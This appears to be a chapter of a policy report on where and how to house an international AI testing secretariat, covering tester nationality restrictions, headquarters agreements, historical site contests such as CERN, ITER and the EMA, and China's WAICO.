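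The September request is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Britain and the United States have shared intelligence for decades and recognise each other's clearances, so doubts about individual testers are unlikely to explain the block. By the official's account, the United States wanted to test first. A treaty could allow for that by giving each developer's home government 30 days with a new system before the secretariat tests it. The secretariat's results would come a month later, and the rule would also need to delay the system's release. But the United States and China could both accept such a rule without trusting each other's citizens.

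The June order is harder to get around because it excluded people by nationality. But officials soon let approved American companies give their foreign staff access, presumably because they could punish those companies for a leak. Officials would have much less power over an international body with legal immunities. To get similar treatment, the secretariat would probably have to accept American observers in the test room and let the developer keep full records, and China would ask for the same.

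Excluding foreign testers may also protect less than governments hope. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that tighter restrictions will not fully stop such technology from spreading, and that restricting a model just before release does not slow development. But the restrictions make tests harder to compare. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in August the White House said it would show its framework for vetting frontier models only to selected companies. If the secretariat's break-in test and the American one gave different results, nobody without access to the framework could find out why.

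Russian employees would be in a weaker position than Chinese ones. China can respond to a refusal by turning away American testers, so both countries lose something. Russia has no leading developer from which to bar foreign testers in return, so the United States and China could each refuse Russian testers without losing anything. The secretariat could still employ Russians to test released systems, check methods and answer members' questions, none of which requires access to unreleased models. It should explain this limit before they sign, because a tester who learns only after moving to Vienna that she may not test unreleased models is likely to leave.

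## Choosing a host state

The host state decides which of a secretariat's staff can enter the country. For a body that wants a Chinese and an American engineer to work on the same test, this may matter more than cheap offices. The choice of host is also hard to undo, because specialists who have settled in one city often resign when their employer moves to another.

### What a host gains and what it controls

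Governments compete to host international organisations. The staff spend their salaries locally, even if they pay no income tax on them, and residents get many of the support jobs. The host's officials can also meet the staff more easily than other governments' officials can. Hosting also brings prestige. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, says that hosting a new AI organisation cements Shanghai's status as a hub.

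Hosts usually provide premises in return for these benefits. Austria built the Vienna International Centre and rents it to the IAEA and the UN for one schilling (about seven cents) a year. In October 2026 Côte d'Ivoire gave the West African Health Organisation a temporary headquarters with 76 offices for about 120 staff. The handover came less than ten months after West African leaders decided on the move, according to ECOWAS's *Côte d’Ivoire officially hands over the keys to the provisional headquarters*. A willing host could therefore probably house an AI secretariat of 150 within a year.

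Free premises are a poor reason to choose a host. If office space costs $10,000 per person a year, free premises for 150 staff would save $1.5 million a year. Paying those staff at Geneva rates instead of Vienna rates would cost about $5 million more a year, if all were mid-career specialists.

The host state's control over entry matters more. The UN's headquarters agreement obliges the United States to let in people the UN has invited, regardless of its relations with their governments. Yet in 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. The General Assembly moved to Geneva for three days to hear him, but a testing laboratory could not move so easily.

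The host state also controls the electricity supply. CERN stopped its accelerators two weeks early in 2022 to reduce demand on the French grid during an energy shortage. An AI secretariat that ran most of its tests on developers' computers would need far less power than CERN, but it would want its own chips to examine published models. American rules on exporting chips to the host state may then matter as much as its electricity supply.

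The host state also affects recruitment in a less obvious way, by controlling access to its labour market. A tester's spouse needs permission to work, which Switzerland makes fairly easy for the families of international staff. Nearby employers also affect hiring and retention. A secretariat in London could hire from Google DeepMind without anyone having to move, but it would also lose staff to DeepMind because they could leave without moving. In Vienna, a tester who left for an AI developer would probably have to move their family, which might make them stay longer or deter them from taking the job at all.

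### What a headquarters agreement promises

The IAEA signed its headquarters agreement with Austria in December 1957. These are the clauses that matter most to technical staff:

| Subject | What Austria agreed to | Use to an AI secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Admit staff, their families and invited experts, with free and prompt visas | Lets both engineers move in |
| Expulsion | Expel nobody for official work, and act against abuses of residence only after consultation | Protects a tester whose findings annoy the host |
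| Premises | Keep police and officials out unless the Director General consents | Protects test tasks and records |
| Rules inside the seat | Let the IAEA make regulations that override conflicting Austrian law there | Could permit break-in tests that a computer crime law forbids |
| Public services | Treat the IAEA's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies | Keeps computers running in a shortage |
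| Communications | Allow codes and sealed bags, without censorship | Lets testers send results safely |
| Legal process | Accept that nobody can sue staff over official acts | Protects testers from developers' lawyers |

The promise of prompt visas has no deadline, which is a serious weakness for a body that needs to hire quickly. A host could keep out a particular engineer without refusing her a visa, by taking eight months to process her application. UNCITRAL's *Advisory Centre as a related organization of the United Nations* sets out what a planned advisory centre needs from its host, including the ability to work in an "accessible, sustainable and independent manner". An AI body should define "accessible" with a specific deadline, such as 15 working days for a visa, and treat an application as approved if the host hasn't responded by then.

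A host state's agreement to admit an engineer does not bind her home government. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even if both people work in Geneva. Home governments could therefore prevent a Chinese engineer from travelling, or an American engineer from sharing controlled technology with her, even if the host state admits both.

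### How three site contests ended

Geneva, Copenhagen, Arnhem and a site near Paris all wanted CERN. In October 1952 its provisional council chose Geneva, which was central, had land to offer, and already hosted international organisations in a neutral country. Copenhagen, the most prestigious of the losing candidates, hosted the theory group until 1957. The group could start work there immediately because it didn't need an accelerator, which CERN had not yet built. Opponents in Geneva forced a referendum in June 1953, which CERN won with about 69% of the vote. CERN's founding convention ruled out military work and required it to publish its results, which probably made the laboratory easier to accept. An AI secretariat that kept dangerous findings secret could not give residents the same assurance.

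The contest over ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, was much harder to settle. By the end of 2003 the European Union, Russia and China favoured Cadarache in southern France, while Japan, the United States and South Korea favoured Rokkasho in northern Japan. The deadlock lasted until June 2005. In May, Europe and Japan had agreed on what the host and the loser would each receive before they knew which they would be, so neither could safely demand too much for either role.

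Japan gave up its bid to host ITER and received the concessions offered to the losing bidder. It would pay about 10% of the construction costs, but Europe promised it 20% of the staff posts, extra contracts for its industry and support for a Japanese director-general. Europe also agreed to help pay for fusion research facilities in Japan. Japan got the director-general and the facilities. But winning posts in a negotiation was easier than persuading engineers to move to Provence, and Japanese nationals have made up only a few per cent of ITER's staff.

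The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, had to leave London because Britain was leaving the EU. Nineteen cities applied to host it. The agency surveyed its staff in 2017 and found that at least 65% would move to the most popular cities, including Amsterdam, but fewer than 30% to several others. It warned that it could not function if so few moved. Ministers voted that November, and Amsterdam won by lot after tying with Milan in the last round.

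In August 2018 the EMA expected to lose about 270 of its roughly 900 staff, or 30%. Some did not want to move, and Dutch employment law did not let the agency keep 135 people on short-term contracts. The agency suspended or postponed work on guidelines, international cooperation and the publication of clinical data. It also still had a London lease until 2039, because a judge ruled that Brexit did not release the agency from it.

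Host states leave a regional bloc less often than they delay visas, but the EMA is not the only agency this has affected. The West African Health Organisation had its headquarters in Burkina Faso, which left the regional bloc in January 2025. A move would disrupt an AI secretariat more than either agency, because a tester who does not want to relocate can find another job within days. If the secretariat lost 30% of its 150 staff, it would have to replace 45 people at once, on top of normal turnover.

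### The organisation China founded in Shanghai

Governments have already founded one AI organisation with its own seat. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China had proposed WAICO a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

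Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). The 37 states include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's population and territory. SESEC calls them members, though a state that has signed must still ratify.

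No G7 or EU country signed on to WAICO, the China-led AI body, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. Australia also stayed out, The Rio Times reported in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*. The Hungarian publication Ludovika noted that Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand were missing, and found Thailand's absence puzzling because its relations with China are excellent. India and South Korea are not on SESEC's list either.

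According to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), the agreement gives decisions to a Council of member states, which acts by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds of those voting. Two thirds of the members must be present. If all 37 signatories ratified, 25 would have to attend, and 17 of them could decide for all 37. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the organisation could start with three members, two of whom could hold a valid meeting.

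WAICO will base members' contributions on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, possibly adjusted for members' wealth. The postal union's top class pays 50 times as much as its lowest ordinary class, whereas the UN's largest contributor pays 22,000 times as much as its smallest. Small members may therefore find WAICO relatively expensive, unless the Council adjusts the scale or outsiders pay. The agreement allows money from other governments, companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It also allows income from joint projects. A developer could presumably finance posts this way, which would create the same conflicts of interest that donors create elsewhere.

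The agreement provides for a Secretariat to carry out the Council's decisions. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC mentions any rule on staff pay, nationality, contract length or protection from governments' instructions. SESEC reported on 7 August that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, so the Council may write such rules later. A government considering membership should ask to see these rules before joining.

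The functions Magliveras lists for WAICO include training, matching countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source software, but not testing or inspection. The agreement also covers only civilian AI. WAICO would therefore start by hiring trainers and programme managers, who are much easier to find than people who can run the break-in test. However, its Council can create subsidiary bodies, which could include a testing unit.

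China still wants more members for WAICO. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). China also invited the European Commission, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which relied on a report in the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. If either accepted, WAICO would become a much stronger candidate to host testers, but neither seems close to accepting.

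### American, European and UN alternatives

The nearest American rival is Pax Silica, which the United States created in late 2025 and the EU has since joined. It aims to secure the supply chains for chips and AI, so it needs trade officials more than AI testers. Altman's forum of governments and experts would be closer to a testing body, but it remains a proposal. The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI in September, which needs only a delegation from each country and no common staff.

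The EU's AI Office already has testers in Brussels, but EU law determines what they do and whom they serve. The Commission could lend some of them to a wider body, though it would have few to spare.

The UN has started a good deal of AI work in Geneva. In July it launched a commission of more than 40 leaders and executives to widen access to AI, but the American and Chinese governments are not part of it. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also describes a project by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, to turn its standard for benchmarking AI models into a shared testing system. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the project. Basing it in a neutral city does not guarantee that the tests will be neutral, and an American developer would want to know who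 had written them. The ITU's deputy head said that binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, suggests starting with much less. In PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, he proposes a small permanent evaluation unit that would use the UN's existing computing centre and invite developers to make voluntary agreements with it like those they have with the British and American governments. He thinks developers might agree because a UN test would give them a credential that people outside those two countries trust, and would spare them dozens of separate national deals. These reasons are sensible, but the American restrictions on British testers since June show that a developer's consent may not be enough.

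Even a network of national AI institutes would probably end up looking for a host state. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) followed networks of national officials, such as the Basel Committee of banking supervisors, over several decades. Many of these networks set up or expanded independent secretariats, and many obtained legal immunities for their staff.

### A neutral seat

A secretariat in Geneva or Vienna could employ both engineers. The IAEA already employs Americans and Chinese in Vienna, and neither Austria nor Switzerland belongs to a military alliance. The engineers' home governments would still decide whether they could leave and what they could discuss.

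Developers would have a modest reason to prefer a host state with no frontier developers of its own. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a verifier whose country hosts frontier developers is less trusted, because it could go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their rivals. It recommends Australia, which has no such developers, but concedes that Beijing would not regard an American ally as neutral. Singapore has a capable institute and has stayed out of WAICO, but it took part in the meeting that founded Pax Silica. Switzerland is perhaps the safest choice politically, though a host that nobody distrusts usually has little power to make developers cooperate.

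The seat would not need to hold any developer's secrets, because teams would test unreleased systems on the developers' premises. Forty tests a year, with four people each, would require 160 return trips. At $5,000 a trip, these would cost $800,000, which is small compared with salaries. Resignations over the time away from home would probably be a bigger problem. A single seat would also involve the least duplication, because it would need only one set of test tasks, one security unit and one personnel office.

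### Two seats

Suppose the secretariat had one office in San Francisco and another in Shanghai. Both would be close to developers, and the two governments would share the prestige. But the United States would issue the visas for one office and China for the other. A Chinese engineer would be most useful in San Francisco, where she could examine American systems, but she would also have the most trouble getting a visa to work there.

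Each government could retaliate if the other refused to admit its nationals, so both might admit a few. But they might just as easily accept two offices staffed by locals testing their own country's systems, which would leave the secretariat with two national staffs instead of an international one.

A divided seat can last a long time, as the European Parliament's has. The Parliament meets in Strasbourg and does much of its work in Brussels. In 2014 the European Court of Auditors estimated that moving everything to Brussels would save €114 million a year, but France can veto the change. For an AI secretariat, the loss of staff posts would matter more than the expense. If a second full office needed 20 more staff for security, computers and management, a secretariat limited to 150 staff would have 20 fewer posts for testers and inspectors.

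### Rival bodies

If WAICO started testing while the United States and its allies built a separate body, the two engineers would almost certainly work in different organisations. American developers would not show unreleased systems to a secretariat in Shanghai, and their government would stop any that wanted to. Chinese developers would be equally unlikely to give an American-led body access before release. After release, the Western body could download and examine many Chinese models, but WAICO would have only an ordinary customer's access to the leading American ones.

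Two bodies with 150 specialists each would need 300 people from a group that could barely staff one. They would compete hardest for good testers from countries in neither bloc, such as a Kenyan researcher who can test safeguards in Swahili. A small state would also have to pay two subscriptions or choose a bloc. The Rio Times points out that an audit accepted in one bloc may not count in the other, so companies would need two sets of experts to answer the same questions.

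The one advantage of duplication is that each body would look for the other's mistakes, as rival powers check the IAEA's work. This works only if both publish their methods, but competing bodies would have reasons to keep them secret. An agreement to repeat ten of each other's tests a year would preserve most of the advantage, and could begin with models that are already public.

### One secretariat with several testing sites

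The weather centre ECMWF kept its head office in Reading when Britain left the EU, opened an office in Bonn for its EU-funded work, and put its supercomputer in Bologna. It therefore lost much less than the EMA did. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban is spread even more widely. Its staff in Vienna analyse data from stations all over the world, including 21 in Australia, according to the Lowy Institute.

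An AI secretariat could put 90 of its 150 people in Geneva and 20 each in San Francisco, Hangzhou and Nairobi. The Geneva staff would write the tests and interpret the results. The American and Chinese sites would need secure rooms near the developers and staff from several countries, so that a refusal by one government would not close them. The Nairobi staff would run tests in local languages. A Kenyan specialist could work there without leaving the country, making her more likely to advise its government one day.

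A host state's data centres also allow trials that a single city could not offer. The Lowy Institute notes that Australia has 160 data centres and that their electricity use might help show whether someone is training an AI system. Researchers could test this method there before asking the United States or China to accept it.

The legal work would be harder for several sites than for one seat. *Extending Autonomy* notes that members of the same organisation grant it different immunities, so a record protected in Geneva might not be protected in Nairobi. Until recently Interpol, whose staff work all over the world, relied mainly on legal protection from its host states. An AI body should therefore keep sensitive results at its main seat and give other sites only what they need for the next test.

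Under this arrangement, both engineers could at least belong to the same staff, and developers could give a local team access without sending anything abroad. It needs more managers than a single neutral seat but far fewer testers than two rival bodies. It can also begin before the great powers agree. The secretariat could open in Geneva with a site in Nairobi, then later add sites in San Francisco and Hangzhou on the same day so that neither government has to go first.

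Each host agreement should also cover how the arrangement ends. The host should give two years' notice, release the secretariat from any lease, pay part of the moving costs, and let staff and their families stay until the new office is ready. A government eager to win the seat will probably accept these terms before the vote but may well refuse them afterwards.
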